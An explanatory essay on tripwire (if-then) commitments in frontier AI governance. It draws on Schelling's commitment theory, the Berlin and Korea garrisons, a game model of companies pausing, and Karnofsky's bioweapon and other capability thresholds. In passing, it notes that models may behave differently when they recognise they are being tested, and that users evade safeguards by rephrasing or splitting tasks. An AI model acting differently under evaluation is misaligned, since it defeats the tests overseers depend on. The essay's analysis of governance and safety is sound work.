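# Tripwire commitments and early restriction in governing frontier AI

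## Three ways to prepare for a dangerous AI capability

A tripwire commitment is a promise to take a stated action when an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches a stated level of ability. Such promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI developers and regulators usually call them if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer will add protections, hold back the release or stop work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated policies for managing such risks in 2025. A company or government can instead restrict models early, before anyone has shown the danger, or watch for signs of danger and choose a response when they appear.

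Suppose a company expects that a model it will finish next year may help amateurs make a biological weapon. Its tests suggest that its current models cannot. What should the company, or its government, do now?

OpenAI was in roughly this position in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some of its upcoming models to reach its high-risk class for biology, and that such models might let even people with no scientific background create dangerous biological agents.

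### Three answers to the question

The company could restrict the model now by leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, refusing detailed biology questions from the general public, or giving access only to laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked. A government could forbid the release of certain models or cap the computation used to train them. Supporters like that early restrictions don't wait for proof of danger, and critics object to them mainly for the same reason.

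Or the company could promise now to act once a stated trigger is reached. OpenAI had done this too, committing not to release a model that reached its "High" level in biology until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. A company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find the danger acceptable, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit fixed in advance guards against such motivated reasoning. They also note that once release depends on a risk estimate, the company has a motive to produce a low one.

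The remaining option is to watch and decide later. A warning indicator is a measurement that people follow for signs of approaching danger, without committing to a response at any particular value. The company might track how well each new model solves laboratory problems, and a government might pay for studies with volunteers or collect reports of misuse. This approach spares people from having to defend a threshold chosen without enough knowledge, but it doesn't require anyone to act when the measurement rises. The argument over what to do starts only then, when the product is nearly ready and rivals are close behind.

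Real policies mix the three. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI described laboratory studies with novices that it still wanted to invest in, and wrote that it was "preparing and implementing mitigations now". Mixing the approaches makes it harder to tell which rule applies when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI later treated two 2025 models, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, as High in capability. It called this a precaution, as Bengio and colleagues recount, because it lacked definitive evidence that they could do what the threshold described. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. At both companies, the working trigger had moved from "the model can do this" to "we cannot rule out that it can", which brings a tripwire much closer to an early restriction.

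### Where a restriction can take hold

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, images and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and with rewards for good answers, and teach it to refuse some requests. They test it throughout. Restrictions during development can limit the computation or the data. Limiting the data looks promising. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering out harmful material before training prevented later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, although filtering may also remove some useful abilities.

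A company can then use the model internally before releasing it. Outsiders know little about this stage. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover their internal use. This gap matters little for the risk that an amateur will build a biological weapon, since amateurs do not have access yet, but it matters much more if the model helps its developer build the next one.

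Developers usually release a model to customers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can block requests, close accounts, add protections overnight or withdraw the model. It can also gradually open access to larger groups.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and on which the model runs, anyone can copy the model, change it and use it unobserved. This greatly helps people with modest skill and resources, who can, for instance, adapt a model to a minority language. But malicious users can also remove the protections, and no one can recall the copies. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests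 of ability. If the lag is the same in biology, a company that keeps a dangerous ability behind its own controls has perhaps a year before something comparable is free to download, unless the publishers of open models also hold back.

### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

A tripwire needs a trigger, and Koessler and colleagues sort the candidates by what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. A developer can work out this figure before training starts. But the figure doesn't measure what the model can do in biology, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only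 as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology when it could provide "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats, in wording quoted by the technology site BGR.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as a combination of likelihood and severity. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI developer might likewise decide that no release may raise the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%, a figure Koessler and colleagues use only as an illustration.

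In principle the risk threshold is the best of these, because danger depends on more than a model's abilities. The same model does more harm where there are many would-be attackers and public health is weak. In practice nobody can estimate that 0.01% with any confidence, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The company or regulator first states how much risk is tolerable. It then traces how a model's help could lead to an attack and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions rest on it, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than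 the danger warrants.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something harmful, to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The cheaper kind is a set of questions. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Uplift studies cost more but come closer to measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, set both groups a harmless task that resembles a step in weapon-making, and compare the results. Early studies found small effects or none, but they often used small groups of participants who may not have resembled real attackers. A later study found that models without the relevant protections gave substantial help.

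The two sorts of test can give quite different impressions. OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold, regardless of how the model compared with the virologists. That decision is defensible, because good advice about a protocol does not give a beginner the equipment, regulated materials or manual skill to carry it out. Still, the decision shows how much judgement is needed to determine from a test score whether a model has crossed a threshold.

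Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk from a capable model, and they usually make up the "then" of an if-then commitment. They include trained refusals, account monitoring, limits on access and protection of the model's weights. For example, a filter can block requests for ways to make a virus spread more easily. Users sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a question or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, so developers use several layers. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI executive put the standard for biology at "near perfection", with people ready to catch whatever the automatic systems miss. No combination of safeguards that Bengio and colleagues reviewed is perfectly reliable.

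### Acting too early and acting too late

The first drawback of acting too early is that the abilities that alarm biosecurity experts are also the ones medical researchers want. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that can reason over biological data and guide experiments may speed up research, but may also help people with minimal expertise recreate a known threat. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens is as useless to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker. The second drawback is that a developer that delays alone may lose customers to a less cautious one, in which case the public forgoes the benefit and still faces the risk. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset have the same worry about each other. Hasty rules can also remain in place after the reasons for them are gone, and Bengio and colleagues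 warn that early action may entrench measures that do not work.

Acting too late can mean an epidemic. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as saying it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. Deaths and the publication of weights are irreversible, but a mistaken delay loses the company months and revenue, and the company can usually end it. That difference is a strong reason for caution about publishing weights. It is a weaker reason for caution when the model stays on the developer's own machines, because the developer can tighten access as soon as trouble appears, although it cannot undo what a user has already learned.

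Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these errors the "evidence dilemma". David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the same problem for technology in general in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: people can still control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

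Early restriction limits a capability while it is still easy to control, but before much is known about the harm it could do. Waiting allows a better-informed decision, though control is harder by then. A tripwire commitment is meant to combine the advantages of both by fixing the response early and acting only when evidence shows that the trigger has been reached. This only partly solves the problem, because people still have to choose the trigger and the response when they know least about the harm.

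Genus and Stirling complain that writers on innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. Collingridge did not think the position hopeless. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and making systems less sensitive to error. For the company with the worrying model, his advice would favour offering access through an API rather than publishing the weights, and setting a review date for any restriction.

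### Four tests for a tripwire

A tripwire can fail at any of four points, whether an army or an AI company sets it. Questions about these points, slightly adapted, also reveal weak early restrictions and weak indicators.

1. Can anyone define the trigger? OpenAI's biology threshold turns on the words "meaningful" and "novice", which two honest readers could take differently. The party that makes the promise and the parties that rely on it need to agree on what would count as crossing the line.

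2. Can anyone measure it? Weapons treaties and national security law stop researchers from testing the real task, so they use harmless substitutes. Models also increasingly tell tests from ordinary use, and may behave differently when they do.

3. Will whoever made the promise keep it? The promised action costs the most on the day it falls due, and a company can usually rewrite its own policy. One study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies found that they had fulfilled them unevenly. What makes a threat or promise believable when keeping it will hurt is the subject of the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of commitment.

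4. Does enough time remain to act? A developer can add a filter quickly, but securing its hardware supply chain and buildings against the most capable thieves would probably take years. Major legislation takes years as well, while the best models improve from month to month. A trigger may therefore have to sit well short of the danger, and the further back it sits, the more it costs in the way that an early restriction does.

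## Schelling's tripwire and the West Berlin garrison

After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied the western part of Berlin, a city well inside communist East Germany. They could not have held it against the Soviet army, but the United States still said it would fight for West Berlin. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why anyone should believe this, and his explanation became the standard account of how a tripwire works.

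In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described stretching a "trip wire" across an enemy's path as one way to commit to a threat. He applied the idea to Berlin in "The Art of Commitment," the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

### Why the threat was hard to believe

Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that Americans would go to war with Russia over France. People fight for their own country almost without deciding to. Fighting for an ally is a choice, and a potential attacker can predict how the defender is likely to choose.

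Suppose Soviet troops had seized West Berlin. The American president could accept a humiliating loss or start a war that might turn nuclear and kill a large part of his own population. Accepting the loss would look better at that point, however firmly he had promised to fight. Soviet leaders could follow the same reasoning and attack, expecting him to give way even if they thought his promise was sincere. Governments also make sincere threats and change their minds when the moment comes, and Schelling expected an adversary to count on what his own children called "one more chance".

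Berlin's location made matters worse for the Americans. According to a story Schelling repeats, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone pointed out that it was not worth a war to him either, he replied that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. If both sides dread a conflict, the side that has to make the last move into it will usually back down. Lawyers speak of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident, and Schelling thought the advantage in a confrontation often went to whichever side could leave that chance to the other.

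A threat may be more believable from a leader who seems unhinged than from a sensible one. Schelling's example came from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist walks safely past the London police because they think he would blow himself up along with them. Schelling doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep up such an act. It has to give up some of its own options instead. If an army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy has to plan for an army that cannot run, even if it would prefer to. Commitment in Schelling's sense means giving up, in advance and in plain view, the choices that would be most tempting in an emergency, or attaching severe penalties to them.

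### What a garrison too small to win could do

West Berlin had about 12,000 Allied troops, about 7,000 of them American. Schelling asked what so few could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die."

An attacker could not take West Berlin without killing or capturing the American soldiers there. A president might have explained away the loss of a foreign city, but doing nothing after thousands of his own soldiers had been overrun would have been much harder to explain. Soviet leaders could see the soldiers and infer that the American government would find it hard not to respond, so the decision to begin a war now lay with the Soviets.

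Schelling thought that retreating from Berlin would also damage American credibility elsewhere, because American promises around the world depended on one another. If the Soviets frightened the United States out of Berlin, they would stop believing its promises to defend other places. That gave Washington a reason to fight for places of little value in themselves. It also limited how many such promises Washington could make, since a country that declares every small territory vital soon loses its credibility.

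The commitment worked best where its limits were exact. Western troops held the western sectors, an area so small that they could hardly overlook even a minor intrusion. The West also had a much vaguer obligation towards the city as a whole. When the East German authorities built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western governments could have read that obligation as a duty to knock the Wall down. They chose a more lenient reading, as the Soviets had probably expected. Schelling suspected that the Wall might never have gone up if the West had been obliged to remove it.

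### The threat that leaves something to chance

Even with the garrison in place, a president whose soldiers have just died still gains nothing by deliberately starting a nuclear war. Schelling answered that the president doesn't have to threaten to start one deliberately.

*The Art of Commitment* gives the example of two passengers in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. The threat becomes more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, because it might then tip over without his choosing it. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance".

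The garrison in Berlin would have resisted a Soviet advance. If it had been pushed back, the Western powers would presumably have tried to restore the boundary, the Soviets would have responded, and eventually both sides might have been unable to stop. Nobody had specified the response in advance or could have predicted where it would end.

Even a small chance of nuclear war can deter an attack, because the loss would be so large. Suppose Soviet leaders valued West Berlin at 10 and counted a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. An attack would stop being worthwhile once they put the chance of nuclear war at about 1%, so they could think the Americans very likely to back down and still decide to leave the city alone. For this reason, Schelling objected in the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* to asking simply whether a tripwire works, which he described as "mistaking two simple extremes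 for a more complicated range of probabilities".

The trouble with this method is that the risk has to be real. To work out how to avoid that risk, Schelling imagined rules backed by a punishment as terrible and certain as the wrath of God. He thought setting up such a system would not be crazy, but only under demanding conditions. Everyone would have to know exactly what triggered the punishment and control their own forces well enough never to trigger it by accident. The threat would also have to be fully believable, with no room for second thoughts by the side that made it. Under these conditions, nobody would cross the line and the punishment would never be carried out.

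Real borders don't meet these conditions. Drunken soldiers wander across them. An East German official on the motorway to Berlin may not have received his orders, or his lorry may really have broken down in the Western convoy's lane. No sane government goes to war over such incidents, so no commitment applies below some level of provocation, and usually nobody can say exactly where that level is.

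### Salami tactics and obvious lines

An adversary can exploit this uncertainty by taking what it wants in small steps. Schelling illustrated these "salami tactics" with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he starts wading, at first no deeper than where he stood. Before long he is swimming, and his parents are only telling him not to go out of sight.

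Governments also test limits in small steps. A state sends an aircraft over a border and, if anyone objects, calls it a navigation error. If nobody objects, it sends another, and eventually claims a customary right. A blockade also works gradually, because nobody goes hungry on the first day. The defender has to decide which step to fight over, when each is too small to justify a fight. Schelling suggested that a country which cannot honour its commitments in every detail might do well to react unreasonably now and then, so that no small step feels safe. That may help an army, but customers and courts would not tolerate it from a regulator.

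It is better to draw the line where there is a natural break. Schelling noticed that people who cannot talk to each other can often still coordinate. He asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York with no agreed place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer is inherently better than the alternatives. Each person picked it because he expected the other to expect it. Such a solution is now called a focal point.

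Both sides in a war usually have something to gain from limits, but they can seldom negotiate them while fighting, so they have to find limits that each can recognise without discussion. In passages of *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling points out that even in 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government able to order its soldiers in the Pacific islands to surrender.

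Schelling expected limits that rest on a difference of kind to hold better than those that rest on a difference of degree. "No gas" is clear, but "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom, and each side will answer in its own favour. The same goes for nuclear weapons. A very small one might do less damage than a heavy conventional bombardment, but everyone can see the line at "none", while one ceiling on explosive power is as plausible as another. Once one side has slightly exceeded the ceiling, the other has no obvious place to expect it to stop. The limit on nuclear weapons has lasted, as Schelling noted with relief in his 1980 preface that nobody had used one since Nagasaki, and nobody has used one in war since.

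People converge on an obvious line because it is conspicuous, but it may lie well away from where the harm begins. A ban on every use of gas also forbids uses that would do little harm, and the parties accept this in exchange for a rule they can all interpret the same way.

### When a trigger helps two companies to pause

Schelling's ideas apply to partners who distrust each other as well as to enemies. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to pause work on a more capable model or race ahead. One company's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

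| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause, but pausing alone is risky. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

If each company thinks there is a one-half chance that the other will pause, the expected payoff is 2 for pausing and 2.5 for racing. Both therefore race and receive 2 each, when they would have received 4 each if both had paused. They race because of what each expects the other to do, not out of greed.

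A public trigger can change those expectations. Suppose both companies announce that they will stop once any model passes a specified test, and an outside laboratory publishes the results. If this raises each company's estimate to 0.8, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. The payoffs in the table stay the same, but the companies now have a common moment to stop, much as Schelling's respondents had a common place and time in noon at Grand Central.

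This works only if the trigger is clear. If a company fully trusts its rival's good faith but sees a 40% chance that the rival will interpret the test result differently and carry on, it puts the chance that the rival pauses at 0.6. Pausing is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the company races. Two honest companies can fail to pause just because each doubts how the other will read an ambiguous score.

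If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to finish would capture most of the market, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Pausing would then be better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company certain that its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing too. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information does not help in this case, and a clear trigger may even do harm, since a company would know exactly when its rival will pause.

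Some form of enforcement has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 on any company that races alone cuts its payoff from 5 back to 3. This restores the original game, in which a company needs to see at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If the fine applies to every company that races, even when its rival also races, the expected payoff is 3*p* for racing and 4*p* for pausing, where *p* is the chance that the rival pauses. Even a slight chance that the rival will pause is then reason enough to pause. Most of the argument over voluntary promises is about which of these games the companies are playing, and that can change as the prize comes nearer.

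### What the archives and surveys show

Schelling wrote when Soviet archives were closed, and he inferred from the peace in Berlin that the garrison had kept it. Documents now available suggest that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the following decade intended to invade West Berlin. Their discussions were about closing access to the city, winning recognition for East Germany and stopping its people from leaving. In the summer of 1961 Warsaw Pact planners worried about how the West would react to a closed border, but do not appear to have considered invading West Berlin even as a contingency.

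*The Art of Commitment* offers defenders of the tripwire a reply. Schelling argued that if a threat is in place before anyone thinks of attacking, no one may ever be tempted to attack, and so no one need ever decide against it. Such a decision would be missing from the records whether the garrison had removed the temptation or there had never been any. This is a fair answer, but it also means that Berlin cannot be strong evidence for the theory.

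Korea is a better test because the attacking side asked about the garrison. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, sought Stalin's support for an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were stationed there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, citing the American presence as one of his main reasons. The Americans then withdrew most of their men. By September the North Koreans counted between 500 and 2,400 American troops, a force that American officials described as a trip-wire. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion and insisted that it be quick, so that the South would fall before help could arrive.

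He was still worried about American intervention as the invasion began, and he hoped to present the Americans with a finished conquest, or fait accompli, that would be too hard to reverse. Schelling had put more weight on poor communication. He cited a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside the line his country would defend, though Schelling conceded that there was no decisive evidence the speech had mattered. In internal documents that have since come to light, the Soviets and Chinese dismissed the speech as a smokescreen.

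The comparison between 1949 and 1950 is imperfect. Communists had taken power in China in the meantime, and Stalin saw the war partly as a way to keep his lead over them in the communist world. The remaining Americans were also mostly instructors, and their government had made no firm public promise. Schelling thought nobody could have confidently predicted in May 1950 what Washington would do. So a weak tripwire failed in Korea, and the case suggests that an attacker who expects to win quickly will care more about the strength of the force in his way than about the anger its loss will cause.

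Germany's attack on Belgium in 1914 suggests the same conclusion, though the argument is counterfactual. Britain had no troops in Belgium. The German plan depended on crossing the country fast enough to defeat France before Russia was ready, which meant taking the fortress city of Liège at once. Liège had 25,000 defenders, though the Belgian chief of staff had estimated that it needed 60,000. German generals expected Britain to join the war eventually but attacked anyway, confident that its troops would arrive too late. A token British force would only have confirmed what they already believed. A large one might have wrecked their timetable, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who had drawn up the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army stood in the way. Nobody can know whether a large force would have prevented the war. Britain in 1914 also could not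 threaten anything like the nuclear disaster that a war over Berlin risked, so the case is weak evidence of how a tiny force performs when the worst outcome is that bad.

American presidents may also not have meant to bind themselves. Schelling recalled that when the administration asked Congress to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued openly that they would leave the Soviet Union in no doubt that the United States would be involved. But those were large units. Historical evidence suggests that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not deploy small contingents to limit their own choices. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, when officials saw that soldiers' deaths might draw the country into an unwanted war, they took steps to make such deaths less likely. Schelling knew that a garrison can create a commitment nobody planned, but these governments tried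 to recover the choices they were supposed to have given up.

The theory also assumes that the public would demand a response to the deaths. Historical support for this is mixed at best. Attacks on two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941 killed 126 men without producing public outrage or retaliation, and the United States withdrew its troops after the losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. In a survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more when the story included the deaths of 20 Americans in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect among British respondents. But people can disapprove of a leader for breaking his word without wanting a war. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the assumption more directly by asking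 about attacks on troops already stationed abroad. They found that deaths raised support for intervention only slightly, and only in some scenarios.

These results weaken the claim that the deaths of tripwire soldiers make war inevitable. They do less to weaken the version that leaves something to chance, because a modest increase in the likelihood of intervention could still deter an attack if the war might go nuclear. Without a danger that large, a tripwire force seems to need to be useful in an attack as well.

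### When the trigger is a capability

An if-then commitment in AI sets a tripwire but has no adversary to deter. Soviet commanders could see the garrison and decide not to advance, but a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't respond to threats. It will appear or fail to appear whatever the company has promised to do about it. As in Schelling's theory, the promise can still hold a company to a decision that it will later be tempted to drop, and give rivals a common point at which to stop. A government could also use an if-then commitment to deter companies by announcing penalties in advance, but then the company is the party deciding whether to cross the tripwire.

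The two cases also differ in who decides whether the trigger has been met. If Soviet tanks had entered West Berlin, nobody would have needed Washington to confirm it. An AI company often chooses the test, runs it and decides what the score means, as OpenAI did when it judged o3's ability in biology. Like the Western governments when the Berlin Wall went up, the company can then choose between a strict reading of its obligation, which would have serious consequences for it, and a lenient one. Even an honest company may prefer the lenient reading.

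Small steps can erode a limit on AI, as in salami tactics, even if nobody plans it. If each new model is slightly better at biology than the last, no single release appears to cross the line, and the company compares each one with a predecessor it has already judged acceptable. Abilities mostly come in degrees, and it is doubtful that developers or states could find lines in AI as clear as "no gas". Giving every model the same fixed test guards against some of this drift, provided nobody adjusts the pass mark.

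A promise to stop is also harder to write than a promise to resist. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from "compellence", his word for making someone act. A deterrent demand is simple because the other side can satisfy it by doing nothing, and it needs no deadline. A demand for action has to state how much, by when and what will count as enough. A company that promises to pause is demanding action of itself. Unless it specifies which work will stop and what would allow that work to resume, it can comply by holding back one product for two weeks while continuing everything else.

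*The Art of Commitment* describes a remedy, adopted by some small countries, for a promiser that doesn't trust its future self. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Swiss soldiers carried a similar instruction in 1940. The governments had put the decision in the hands of people who were less likely to waver. A company could do something similar by letting an outside body run the test and giving that body, by contract or by law, the power to halt a release. Schelling warned that such arrangements can be very dangerous. They are dangerous for armies because an automatic response to a false alarm can start a war. A false alarm about a model only delays it, so a company can safely bind itself more tightly than an army can.

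## If-then commitments and the bioweapons example

A company that promises to act at a capability threshold has to say where the threshold lies, how it will test whether a model has reached it and what must be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky worked out these details for bioweapons in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He had helped to develop the idea of such commitments a year earlier with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

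### From the threat to the halt

Karnofsky starts from the premise that few people know how to make a biological weapon and hardly any of them want to. He cites an estimate given to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. An expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by looking at photographs of the work and explaining what had gone wrong. If a model could do the same, everyone with access to it would have a coach. Strict controls on the sale of synthetic DNA might still stop the beginner, so the danger depends partly on factors other than AI.

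Karnofsky's tripwire specifies who is using the model as well as what the model can do. The user is a beginner with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no specialist experience. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The figures are only examples, and he leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Even so, two evaluators would disagree less about this tripwire than about OpenAI's phrase "meaningful assistance".

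The ideal test would be an uplift study in which beginners tried to make the weapon itself. Nobody can run that study, and versions with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play a future model and advise beginners over a chat service. This would show where beginners most need help and test the assumption behind the whole threat, that remote advice is enough for them to succeed. It would not measure any existing model, but researchers could turn the transcripts into quick automatic tests.

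Most testing in 2024 used much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that cannot answer them would make a poor adviser, but a high score does little to show that it would make a good one, as OpenAI found when o3 beat most of the virologists. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly or withholding useful tools, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest a model is close to having the ability.

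He asks for two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. A team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, checks this by trying to break the protections, and approves them only if every attempt fails. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

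A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appear, before it has trained a model it cannot store securely. Google DeepMind's policy at the time was looser. If its safeguards were late, the company could pause work or adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

The same reasoning could rule out publishing the weights of any model past the tripwire. Karnofsky left that question open. He thought some risks might justify tighter protection of closed models but not the loss of open ones.

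### Six candidate tripwires

Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) asked which other abilities deserve this treatment. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

He set five criteria. The ability has to connect to a plausible way of harming society. The safeguards have to be difficult, because a company can adopt easy ones at the first sign of trouble. The possible damage has to be very large, and he looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The description has to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. And the ability has to be one that might appear fairly soon.

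The damage criterion excludes many abilities. A model that is very good at fraud might cause early losses, but banks would respond with better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before total losses grew large enough to meet the criterion. Six abilities remained on his list.

| Ability | What could go wrong | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon | Far more people could attempt a mass-casualty attack | Novices try safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
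| Raising a mid-level state's weapons programme to the standard of top experts in 2023 | More states could secretly develop advanced weapons | People with some expertise try legal tasks that normally need the best specialists |
| Raising a mid-level state's remote hacking to the standard of the top intelligence services | Attacks on power and water supplies, or large thefts of secrets | Specialists try difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
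| Finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws much faster | Attackers could outpace the people who repair software | Researchers use the model, and evaluators see whether they find more flaws |
| Changing people's views or votes at much lower cost | Manipulated elections, or money turning more easily into power | A randomised comparison with conventional campaigning |
| Doing the work of a leading company's AI researchers at similar cost, or otherwise greatly speeding up AI progress | Other dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards | Tasks from real AI research, and checks for faster progress |

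A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless, but no better test would be available to prove it. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then act as if the model may well have the ability being tested. Limit evals also help people design cheaper tests, which can check for skills a model would need to pass the limit eval.

The case for these tripwires varies in strength. Karnofsky compared a biological attack with the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused trillions of dollars in losses, but he thought the argument for very high damage was weaker for both kinds of hacking. The tripwire for AI research differs from the rest because that capability could lead to all the others. He estimated that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that a model able to replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. A developer would then need to prepare for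 many dangers at once. He based the list on rough damage estimates and conversations with company staff, government institutes and outside experts. He expected further analysis to remove some entries or add others.

### Agreement between people who disagree

A limit that applies immediately imposes the same burden whether the danger is near or imaginary. The expected burden of a conditional promise depends on how likely people think it is that the tripwire will be crossed. Someone who sees a 5% chance that a model will cross it in the next three years expects about a twentieth of the burden of the safeguards in that time, plus the burden of testing. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects strong safeguards soon. Both can accept the same rule, which is largely why Karnofsky preferred conditional promises.

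The agreement is only partial. People who expect the danger soon will want a wider buffer and will be less reassured when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky concedes that the framework may never be cautious enough for those who think the risks are huge and imminent.

A promise of this kind also gives a company a timetable. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years can work out how many security engineers it needs now. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, reported that companies with such policies put more staff and resources into safety and security, because unfinished safety work could one day delay their next model.

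The idea spread quickly. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. By February 2025 there were up to 20 signatories. Like the *International AI Safety Report*'s count of twelve companies, that figure measures how common the policies had become, not how strict they were. Koessler and colleagues note that the Seoul text let signatories define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, so two companies could honour it with very different rules.

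Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper lists many limitations of if-then commitments. The science was new, and he warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Nobody can rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, or know in advance that a safeguard will be worth the benefits it delays. Planners may prepare for the wrong danger. If-then commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, for which he thought it might be better to watch and respond. Voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, so he expected the framework to need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination.

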